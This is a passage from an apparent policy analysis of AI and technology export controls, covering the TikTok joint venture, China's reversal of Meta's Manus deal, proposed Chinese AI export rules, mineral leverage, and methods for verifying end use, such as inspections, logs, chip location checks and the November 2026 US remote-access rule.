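The case for the law rested more on what China could do than on what it had done in the United States. A federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2024, while noting that the government admitted having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk to Americans' data, and did not decide whether the fear of manipulation would have been enough to justify it.

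In 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets to an American company. China responded by adding algorithms to its export-control catalogue, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. ByteDance then needed a licence to transfer its recommendation technology. China could therefore block any sale that included the algorithm, even if Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok or leave the United States.

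In September 2025, after a round of trade talks in Madrid, Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said China and the United States had reached a basic consensus that included licensing the algorithm. He added that his government would review the technology export under Chinese law. In a statement that October, China's commerce ministry promised to resolve the TikTok issues properly and made commitments on export controls, farm goods and fentanyl.

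### What the arrangement provides

A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app on 22 January 2026. Most of the public detail comes from its own announcement, which Mynavi News' *TikTok、米国事業の移管を完了* (2026) summarises, and from a letter by its general counsel. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quotes the letter in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026).

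| Subject | What the parties have said | What they have not published |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX hold 15 per cent each, and ByteDance 19.9 per cent. American investors hold a majority overall. | Any rights ByteDance has by contract beyond those of a shareholder |
| **Algorithm** | The venture retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data. | The terms of ByteDance's licence: price, length, grounds for ending it, and limits on changing the code |
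| **Data** | Data on American users stay in Oracle's US cloud. ByteDance's staff and outside systems may not access them directly. | What ByteDance learns indirectly, for example through advertising or sales |
| **Content** | The venture decides what to remove and sets the safety rules. | Whether the licence protects any content rules already in the algorithm |
| **Oversight** | Outside American experts audit security, and reviewers inspect the source code. | The results, and whether anyone tests the feed for political bias |

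Silver Lake and Oracle are American, but MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company, so the American majority depends on smaller investors, who share the remaining 35.1 per cent. Most of the seven directors are American. Shou Zi Chew, who runs TikTok's global business, is also on the board, according to BGR's *TikTok In America Is Now US-Owned With Major Changes Coming* (2026).

ByteDance may still run part of TikTok's US business. In September 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company would keep TikTok's US business operations while giving up control of data, content and the algorithm.

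Trump thanked Xi for "ultimately, approving the deal". No Chinese export licence for the algorithm is public, so it is unclear what Beijing approved. It might have licensed a single copy or a continuing supply of improvements.

The difference matters under American law. The 2024 act requires the President to find that a sale rules out any operational relationship with the former owner, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". A venture that received one copy of the algorithm and now runs it alone could plausibly meet this test, but regular updates from ByteDance would be much harder to reconcile with it. Trump made the required finding in September 2025, four months before the deal closed.

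### Does retraining remove the danger?

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, call the licence an obvious loophole. ByteDance seems to keep ownership of the underlying algorithm, and the licence's terms might forbid the venture to remove controls that the Chinese government requires. They also doubt that retraining on American data would remove every bias. They want the venture to publish the licence and let independent researchers test the feed.

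How well retraining removes a bias depends on whether the bias was learnt from data or written into the code. If the algorithm learnt from past data to favour certain videos, retraining it from scratch on new data should remove most of that preference, but some may survive if the venture only continues training the existing model. A rule written into the code, such as one that lowers the rank of videos on a certain subject, would survive either kind of retraining until someone found and deleted it. The venture has not said publicly which kind it does. Its code reviews could find a written rule but are less likely to find a learnt preference, which is spread across the model's weights.

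The Office of Legal Counsel defended the arrangement in a July 2026 opinion, which concluded that a ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied. The ban covers apps from ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited", and the Office read "owned" to mean a controlling stake. It noted that under the 2024 act, a company counts as foreign-controlled only when a foreign holding reaches 20 per cent, and ByteDance holds 19.9. It also argued that a minority shareholder cannot undo the venture's security rules, which in its view make the app at least as secure as other social networks. In August the director of the White House budget office followed the opinion and allowed TikTok on government devices in a memo, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

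Critics including Masnick, Bode and colleagues argue in *tiktok ban*, a series of Techdirt posts, that the law as written still prohibits the app because ByteDance still owns a significant share. They also argue that the alarm was never justified, since users have kept the same app throughout. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) saw "very little benefit for very high risk" in putting the app on official phones, according to EPIC's *FedScoop* (2026).

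The Office's factual case is weaker than its legal one. It relied on the general counsel's letter for how the venture works, and it accepted that different facts could cast doubt on its reading of "owned". Its opinion discusses data leaks at length but has very little on what the feed promotes, and it does not mention an algorithm licence.

Even so, the arrangement probably reduces the risk of manipulation. The working copy is in Oracle's cloud, so ByteDance should not be able to change it secretly from Beijing, as it could when it ran the app. American users kept TikTok, and ByteDance apparently kept its intellectual property. The United States also has little reason to fear a sudden cut-off, because the venture already has its copy. However, that copy may become outdated, and ByteDance could sue over its use.

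### Manus and companies that move abroad

China also stopped a transfer after the company had moved and the buyer had paid. Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, made Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. In the summer of 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

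Chinese authorities opened an investigation shortly after the announcement. Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus* (2026), a partly automated article, reported that they barred two of the three founders from leaving China in March 2026 and that the state planning agency ordered the parties to reverse the sale in April. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* reported that Meta had to return the Chinese assets and remove the transferred data and technology from its systems within weeks. Meta maintained that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law".

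By June Meta had cut Manus off from its internal data and told staff to stop using the product. The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It told certain users it would delete the data they had generated since the sale, citing "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*).

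The case shows that China can enforce restrictions on an AI company that has moved abroad, but its ability to do so depended on the company's remaining ties to China. Two founders were there, and former investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, planned to cooperate. A company with no people, investors or assets left in China would be much harder to pressure. The legal basis also differed from TikTok's. Officials accused the parties of breaking technology export rules but issued the order under China's security review of foreign investment, so the case does not settle how far the catalogue applies outside China.

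The order also could not fully reverse the transfer. Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own systems. It could delete code and data, but its engineers presumably remember what they learnt in those months.

Chinese commentators blame American policy for such moves. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* argues that some American funds required the companies they had backed to leave China entirely because of American limits on investment in Chinese AI. On this account, the Chinese rules defend against a forced transfer. This leaves founders and foreign investors in a difficult position, since the American government wants the company to leave China and the Chinese government may block its sale once it has left.

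### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October China proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and five in biomedicine. The proposal was open for comment until 15 November, but one part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register any export of the 40 technologies in advance. The requirement also applies if control of the technology passes to a foreign owner, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials could now learn of a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus before it closed.

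The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category of data. It would also restrict exports of the weights, source code and other core technology of the most capable models. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters (weights), or if it ranked among the world's best. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads these criteria as alternatives, so meeting one would be enough. The threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in BIS's abandoned rule on model weights.

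The two governments differ most over use through a network. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the Chinese restrictions would not cover access through an API, a website or an app. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic restricted such access. Under the Chinese proposal, installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would count as an export. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the ministry promises quick procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. If it keeps that promise, Chinese developers could continue to publish their weights, but officials would still decide how automatically licences were granted.

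According to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), the medical additions would stop a Chinese company from selling a foreign buyer its platform for developing cell and gene therapies, but the company could still license the platform or supply a particular drug. Exporting technology for discovering new treatment targets would require a licence, with automatic approval for public-health emergencies and humanitarian relief. Exporting technology for some genetic modification of pathogens would be prohibited, with no such exceptions. A rival's patients could therefore get the medicine while Chinese companies kept the technology for designing more, much as if the company in the outbreak example sent doses and designs but kept its model.

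The ministry said the restrictions would prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that Beijing had chosen industries where China has a growing edge. Both explanations fit the draft, because a ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code is easy to defend on safety grounds, while a ban on exporting advanced solar-cell technology looks more like protecting a commercial lead.

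### Minerals for chips

China has more leverage from mineral licences than from AI licences because American buyers have fewer substitutes for its minerals. It produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025 and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Even without a ban, a licence requirement gives the ministry power over a factory's supply, because the ministry can delay an application or ask more questions about the end user.

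In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a step widely seen as retaliation for American chip restrictions. According to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025), the ban caused shortages, and some companies got supplies through third countries. Such purchases weaken a ban, though they probably raise the price. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China also began to require licences for seven rare earths, metals used in products from smartphones to fighter jets.

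The clearest trade of minerals for technology came at the end of October 2025. China agreed to suspend for a year a further set of export restrictions, including new ones on rare earths. In return, the United States agreed to suspend its September expansion of the Entity List. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 November 2026.

Leverage of this kind has limits, and it did not prevent the American chip restrictions of 16 November 2026, which the ministry said violated the two presidents' understandings. The ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. A researcher at a Chinese state academy called this a sign of "goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The extension may also have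 reflected caution, because a threat to cut off supplies becomes less effective once China carries it out and buyers start paying for mines elsewhere.

Even with the extension, exporters of these minerals still need ordinary licences, and the ban on supplying American military users remains, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

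In September the two governments extended the wider truce, which covers tariff relief and the suspended rare-earth restrictions, by two months, to 10 January 2027. Washington had considered three to six months, and Beijing wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026). Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said China could accept two months because the United States could not replace Chinese rare earths in that time. Short extensions also ease the commitment problem a little, since each side can soon withdraw its concessions if the other breaks its word. But a factory can't plan its supplies two months at a time, so short extensions encourage American buyers to look for other suppliers.

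By late November the governments were negotiating another extension but had not announced one. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 per cent on Chinese goods, and China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to respond. If the truce lapses on 10 January, the minerals ban is due to stay suspended for another 17 days, unless China brings it back sooner.

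## Checking how a transfer is used

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied under a 1956 agreement. India had promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and it maintained that it had kept this promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

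Canada had almost no way to check how India used the CIRUS reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, began work only in 1957, and the two governments never placed the reactor under IAEA inspection. Nobody from outside India measured how much plutonium the reactor produced, or followed the used fuel to the nearby plant where Indian engineers extracted the plutonium. The agreement didn't say whether a nuclear explosion could count as a peaceful use. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told Indira Gandhi that Canada would treat any nuclear test as a breach, but she did not accept this interpretation. Canada knew about the disagreement three years before the test but had no agreed way to settle it.

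After the test, Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India, then ended it in 1976. It did not sign a new agreement until 2010. The main supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines they published in 1978 closed several of the gaps. A recipient had to promise not to use what it received for any nuclear explosive, whatever the stated purpose, and accept IAEA inspection of those items. It also needed the supplier's consent before passing on the most sensitive items. In 1992 the group made most exports conditional on inspection of all the recipient's nuclear material, including material it had produced itself.

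### Declared uses and site visits

Most licences for AI systems and chips still begin with a declared use, as Canada's agreement did. The buyer states in writing who will use the item and for what. This doesn't prove how the item will be used, but it gives the supplier grounds to punish a lie. A precise statement also makes later evidence easier to judge. "Medical research" would cover almost anything a hospital's military partner wanted to do, but an inspector can compare "designing antibodies against influenza, on these 40 machines" with what is in the room.

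The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) routinely asks for declarations of how a transferred item will be used. For sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, it also requires the exporter to certify that the recipient has shown it has adequate security procedures. BIS still presumes that it will refuse requests to move the chips from one company to another inside China (Federal Register, 2026). A state can evade a declaration by lying in it or by changing the use later.

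Officials visit the buyer's premises to check whether the use has changed, matching serial numbers against the licence and questioning the staff. A visit can prove that a cytometer is still in the hospital that bought it, but it proves less about a chip, because servers look the same whether they are used to read X-rays or design toxins.

BIS has made end-use visits for decades, but in China it depends on the commerce ministry to arrange them. In October 2022, after long delays, it adopted a policy of considering a company for listing if its government prevents a visit, as Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) describes. The company can first go on the Unverified List, which names organisations BIS has been unable to check and bars exporters from using licence exceptions for them. If the government keeps refusing, the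 company can then go on the Entity List. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) notes that BIS gave China as its example of a government that might do this.

The policy penalises companies for something they may not control, but it seems to have had some effect. In February 2022, BIS put two sites run by WuXi Biologics, a Chinese maker of biological medicines, on the Unverified List because it had been unable to check how they used American bioreactor parts. It removed both by the end of that year after completing its visits. A determined state can still defeat a visit without refusing it, because if officials need weeks to arrange one, the buyer has time to move the sensitive work to another building and return the licensed machine to where it is supposed to be.

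### How many sites to visit

No inspectorate can visit every site, so it has to choose some, preferably at random. Suppose that a rival declares 100 sites and that 5 of them cheat. (The numbers are invented.) If inspectors pick 10, they miss all the cheats only if all 5 are among the 90 sites they leave out. The chance of that is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

so they catch at least one with a probability of about 42 per cent. If they visit 30 sites, the same calculation gives about 84 per cent. To reach 95 per cent they would have to visit 45.

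The table adds three less favourable cases.

| Sites visited | 5 declared sites cheat | 5 cheat, and each visit has an even chance of noticing | 1 declared site cheats | All the cheating is at secret sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 42% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| **30** | 84% | 56% | 30% | 0% |
| **100** | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

The last column shows the method's weakness. The formula assumes that every site used for cheating is on the list from which inspectors draw their sample. If the rival does its forbidden work in a building it never declared, visiting all 100 declared sites finds nothing, and the clean results may make the supplier more confident. A state that expects random visits has a strong incentive to cheat this way. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material. The inspectors uncovered the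 programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and the IAEA then obtained wider powers to look for undeclared work.

Inspectors therefore need other ways to find sites, such as satellite images, customs data, electricity records or informants. These can work for a large AI data centre, which uses as much power as a town. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could use such records to identify a centre that had bought more chips than it declared, but the records would be little help in finding a biological design tool that runs on a few machines in a university basement.

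### Usage logs and customer checks

An API provider can use its logs to prove which account asked for a molecule and when, but not who made the request or how the answer was used. A company that rents out chips usually knows less. It records how many chips each customer used and for how long, but customers run their own software, so the company may be unable to tell a cancer study from a weapons project.

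An operator may edit its log before an inspector reads it. One safeguard is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous code, and to send the latest code regularly to an outsider. If anyone alters an old entry, all the later codes change and no longer match the outsider's copy. If the codes do match, the inspector can tell that nobody changed the earlier entries after the code was sent, but not whether the operator logged everything.

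AI companies use logs every day, and the American accusations of distillation were based largely on logs. But no public agreement lets one rival's inspectors read logs held in the other's territory. A state can also avoid a provider's notice by spreading its queries over many accounts and several providers, and a state that has the model's weights keeps the logs itself.

Suppliers check customers to find out who is behind an account or order. They ask for registration papers, the owners' names and the parent company's location, then compare these with government lists. This shows who owns the customer on paper, but it fails when a front company places the order or when nobody looks beyond a distributor, as happened with Plexon's brain recorders.

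These checks have become harder to make in China. Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told Kharon (2026) that exporters used to be able to require a Chinese distributor to give the full Chinese and English names of its end users. Beijing has since told Chinese businesses to ignore some American sanctions, and he expects fewer businesses to cooperate, although some may still care more about pleasing their foreign suppliers. A distributor may therefore have to break either its contract or Chinese law.

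### Chips that report where they are

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. The chip holds a secret key for signing messages. A server at a known place sends it an unpredictable number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds has come from at most 750 km away. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies this quickly can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away.

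A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. A state with a good laboratory could try to extract the chip's key and leave it in Malaysia, in a small device that replies on time, while the chip goes to China. It could also take the chip offline. A chip that stops replying is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove diversion, since chips also break down.

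Some of this technology exists. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their rough location. The US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), though a tracker follows only the box or server that contains it. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, opposed requiring "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). Its members would have to build the mechanisms and might lose sales because of them, but the group is right that nobody has tested one against a government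 trying to break it. Chip tracking was still a proposal in the Senate in November 2026, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

A more forceful idea is a chip that slows down or shuts off unless the supplier renews its licence, a signed permission that covers a set period or amount of computing. The licence doesn't show how the buyer uses the chip, but it limits the damage once another check has found cheating. With monthly renewals, a buyer caught today could go on using the chip for up to a month. Weekly renewals would shorten that to a week, but a diplomatic quarrel or a faulty server could then cut off a hospital's diagnostic software within a week.

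Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by paying for a licence, so the basic method works. But a state would have much more reason than those customers to break the lock or steal the signing key, and it could save up permissions before it cheated. No leading AI chip is known to need licence renewals to keep running, and Nvidia has publicly rejected building in a "kill switch". A buyer that fears being cut off will be slow to accept a chip designed to make that possible, and Chinese officials are suspicious of the idea. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown, and the company denied that the chip could do either.

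### What nobody can take back

A renewable licence can disable a machine, but it has no effect on what people have already copied or learnt. Nuclear inspectors can check for missing plutonium by weighing it. If 10 kg went into a store and 9 kg are left, someone has to explain the missing kilogram. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so inspectors can't detect a copy by checking what remains. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

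A recipient can't prove that it has deleted a model. It can wipe a server in front of an inspector, but it can't show that no other copy exists. A contract can require deletion, but refusing updates and support is a weak penalty if the copy works well without them. A copy becomes less valuable as better models appear, but it remains just as dangerous, because a model that can help to make a pathogen more harmful will still be able to do so in ten years.

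Skills are just as hard to recover. Canada withdrew its help from India, but Indian engineers kept the CIRUS reactor running until 2010 and built a series of power reactors based on a Canadian design. Likewise, after a scientist loses access to a foreign design tool she has used for a year, she will still know which experiments are worth running. For weights and training, the useful checks are therefore those a supplier makes before the transfer. Chips and API access leave more room for later checks, because the supplier can still cut something off.

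### The rule of 16 November 2026

The United States has applied several of these checks to chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect three days later. American rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia and log in from Beijing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's stated aim, which is to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology".

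Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, rents out chips in this way. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas rentals by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If that is about right, location checks address the smaller problem, smuggling, because a rented chip in Malaysia is where its licence says it should be.

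One of the rule's two licence requirements applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance "to or for" companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H200s or 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. BIS adds up the computing power provided to all restricted customers at a site, so two Chinese companies renting 400 H200s each would together exceed the limit. It also combines the totals of sites that share work over a network.

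The other requirement is that suppliers obtain a licence to send advanced chips, whatever their intended use, to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS believes present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month who received which chips, how many and where (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

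WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the worldwide requirement has no such exemption for data centres run by American companies. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a licence unless its supplier knows that it will rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers. BIS has good reason to treat American owners differently, since it can demand their records and fine them, but an owner's nationality is weak evidence of who is using the chips.

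Companies are responsible for most of the checking. A supplier must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't say, Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) read the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. On either reading, a careful supplier won't ship without the information.

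The duty continues after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", so an operator can need a licence for chips installed years ago. Data centres that already rent large amounts of capacity to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

At the same time, the new rule abolishes one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's own checks, a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the scheme, and a later version required some approved operators to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The new rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced licence requirement for model weights.

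### What the threshold misses

The rule targets companies that train very large models. Training a model with 10^26 operations on 750 H200s would take more than ten years if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. Renting from several unconnected data centres wouldn't help much, because the chips have to work together to train one model, and BIS would count the sites as one if they were connected. Unconnected sites can still run a finished model, since each copy can answer questions on its own.

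Biological models are much smaller. The protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train. On the same assumptions, a renter could train it on 750 H200s in about six weeks and stay just under the threshold. The rule may therefore slow a Chinese rival to Mythos but do little about the tools that worry biosecurity experts.

It also exempts computing power for "commercial recommender systems", meaning software "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank or suggest commercial products, services or content. Supporters of the law against TikTok feared this kind of software when China could use it to influence what Americans saw. The exemption makes sense if the rule's purpose is to slow the training of general-purpose models, but compliance is hard to check because chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and the exporter only has to send BIS a report.

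BIS's authority is uncertain too, because the bill that would let it license remote access has still not become law. WilmerHale questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without that bill. BIS has clearer authority to restrict shipments of chips than to restrict what a Malaysian company does with chips it already owns.

### China's response

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused the United States of interfering in China's normal trade with other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and urged both sides to settle their differences through talks. But a week later, the commerce ministry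 extended the suspension of its minerals ban.

Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that Washington had issued the rule hastily because of domestic political pressure and rivalry between departments. Some American evidence supports him. BIS described the rule in its announcement as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, also attributed the rule to that controversy, VOA reported. But Chinese companies were renting these chips long before the scandal, so the rule could address a real problem even if the scandal prompted officials to act.

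Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) gives a more detailed Chinese objection to the checks themselves. It examines an earlier draft rule that BIS withdrew in March. The scholars expected companies buying more than about 1,000 advanced chips to have to disclose what a data centre was for, who rented it, how it made money and even how the models in it were designed, which they called "a largely one-way transparency requirement". A company that refused would probably get no chips, but if it agreed, it might lose its secrets and its customers' trust. The scholars also warned that American officials could claim a right to enter data centres in other countries and read the operating logs, making the buildings resemble American enclaves.

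The scholars relied on leaks and filled some gaps by guessing from older American schemes. The November rule partly confirms their prediction. It requires information about customers and their owners, and it gives nothing comparable in return. The law firms' accounts of the rule don't mention any duty to reveal a model's design. China has also made intrusive demands. In 2025 foreign manufacturers complained that they had to give details of their production and customers when applying for Chinese rare-earth licences. This weakens China's standing to complain, but it doesn't answer the objection, since a company in Malaysia or Germany can face both sets of demands.

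### Checks that give less away

One reply is to make inspection reciprocal. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket factory in Utah while American inspectors lived beside one in Votkinsk. This was possible because each side had the same kind of missile for the other to inspect. American data centres don't depend on Chinese chips, so China would need something else to inspect. China forbids supplying its rare earths to American arms makers, so it might ask to check that none reach them. But a factory that makes magnets for both hospital scanners and missiles would be unlikely to let Chinese officials in. Reciprocal inspection is fairer, but it exposes more secrets, which may make rivals less likely to agree to it.

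Neutral inspectors could see the secrets and report only their conclusions, much as the IAEA does. It is hard to find inspectors who understand advanced AI systems and are trusted by both sides, because most people with that expertise work for a few companies in the two rival countries. Inspections can also lose their neutrality. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. Chinese officials would remember that if a UN team asked to enter a data centre.

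A third possibility is a check that reveals only whether the rules have been kept. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on instruments that would measure plutonium from a warhead behind a screen and show only a green or red light, to hide the details of the design. They built prototypes, but the project ended in 2002 and no treaty used them. Part of the problem was that the warhead's owner worried that the instrument would leak secrets, while the inspector worried that the owner had rigged it.

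A data centre could do something similar with cryptography. BIS mainly needs to know whether restricted companies are using more than 12 million units of processing performance. Existing methods could let a data centre and BIS compare the centre's customer list with a list of restricted companies and learn only whether those companies' total use is above the limit. BIS would not see the names of the other customers, and the data centre would not have to describe anyone's models. The weak point is the customer list, because an operator that leaves out a Chinese customer will pass the check.

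Signed counts of the work each chip has done would make it harder for an operator to hide a customer. The customers' totals would have to add up to the chips' total, so omitting a customer would leave a gap, as missing plutonium does in a nuclear inventory. The operator could still hide the gap by adding the work to an honest customer's account. To detect this, an inspector would have to ask randomly chosen customers to confirm their totals, which raises the sampling problem again. This check also works only for data centres that the inspector knows about.

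## Agreeing on limits with allies and other suppliers

A buyer that dislikes one supplier's checks can look for another. In the earlier worked example, a seven-month delay was worth 42, more than the diplomatic harm of 30. If another country will sell an equivalent next month, the delay is worth only 6, and refusing mostly gives the sale to a competitor.

Suppose two countries make the same system. Using invented numbers again, each would gain 4 by selling it to a rival and lose 10 if the rival got it from either of them. A country that sells ends up with 4 − 10 = −6. A country that refuses loses nothing if the other also refuses, and 10 if the other sells. It should refuse only if it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to refuse too.

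That is easy to believe of one close ally but harder to believe of many suppliers. If ten other countries make the system and each is 90 per cent likely to refuse, independently of the others, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35 per cent, and selling becomes the better choice. Agreements between suppliers therefore work best for items that few countries can make. They also require suppliers to fear similar things. A country that would suffer harm of only 3 is better off selling whatever the others do, unless they pay or pressure it to refuse.

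The other supplier may not be a government or even a company. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but free programs such as PGP spread around the world anyway. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) argues that the restrictions hurt American companies without any real security benefit. It also notes that today's best AI models differ from encryption software because their owners can keep them behind an API and they usually need a data centre to run. Neither difference fully applies to open-weight models, some of which need much less hardware.

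### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export restrictions through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris around 1950. Its members eventually numbered 17 and included most of NATO, along with Japan and Australia. They agreed on common lists of items to keep from the Soviet bloc, and any member could block another's request to sell one of the most sensitive items.

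In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, shipped four nine-axis milling machines to the Soviet Union. The machines could carve large ship propellers very precisely, which helps make a submarine quieter. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controllers. CoCom's rules barred the sale, so the companies told their governments they were exporting simpler equipment.

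CoCom learnt of the deal in late 1985 from a former employee of a Japanese trading company that had taken part in it. The Japanese government at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. After the affair became public in 1987, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and in 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. By then, the machines had been in use in a Leningrad shipyard for several years.

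The Toshiba case shows that a shared control list protects its members only as well as the weakest licensing office enforces it. Japan and Norway had both agreed to the rule, but neither checked the paperwork well enough. Toshiba's machines probably helped make later Soviet submarines quieter, but nobody can say how much. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, partly because John Walker, an American spying for the Soviet Union, had revealed how easily the US Navy could track them. Norwegian investigators also found that companies in other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools.

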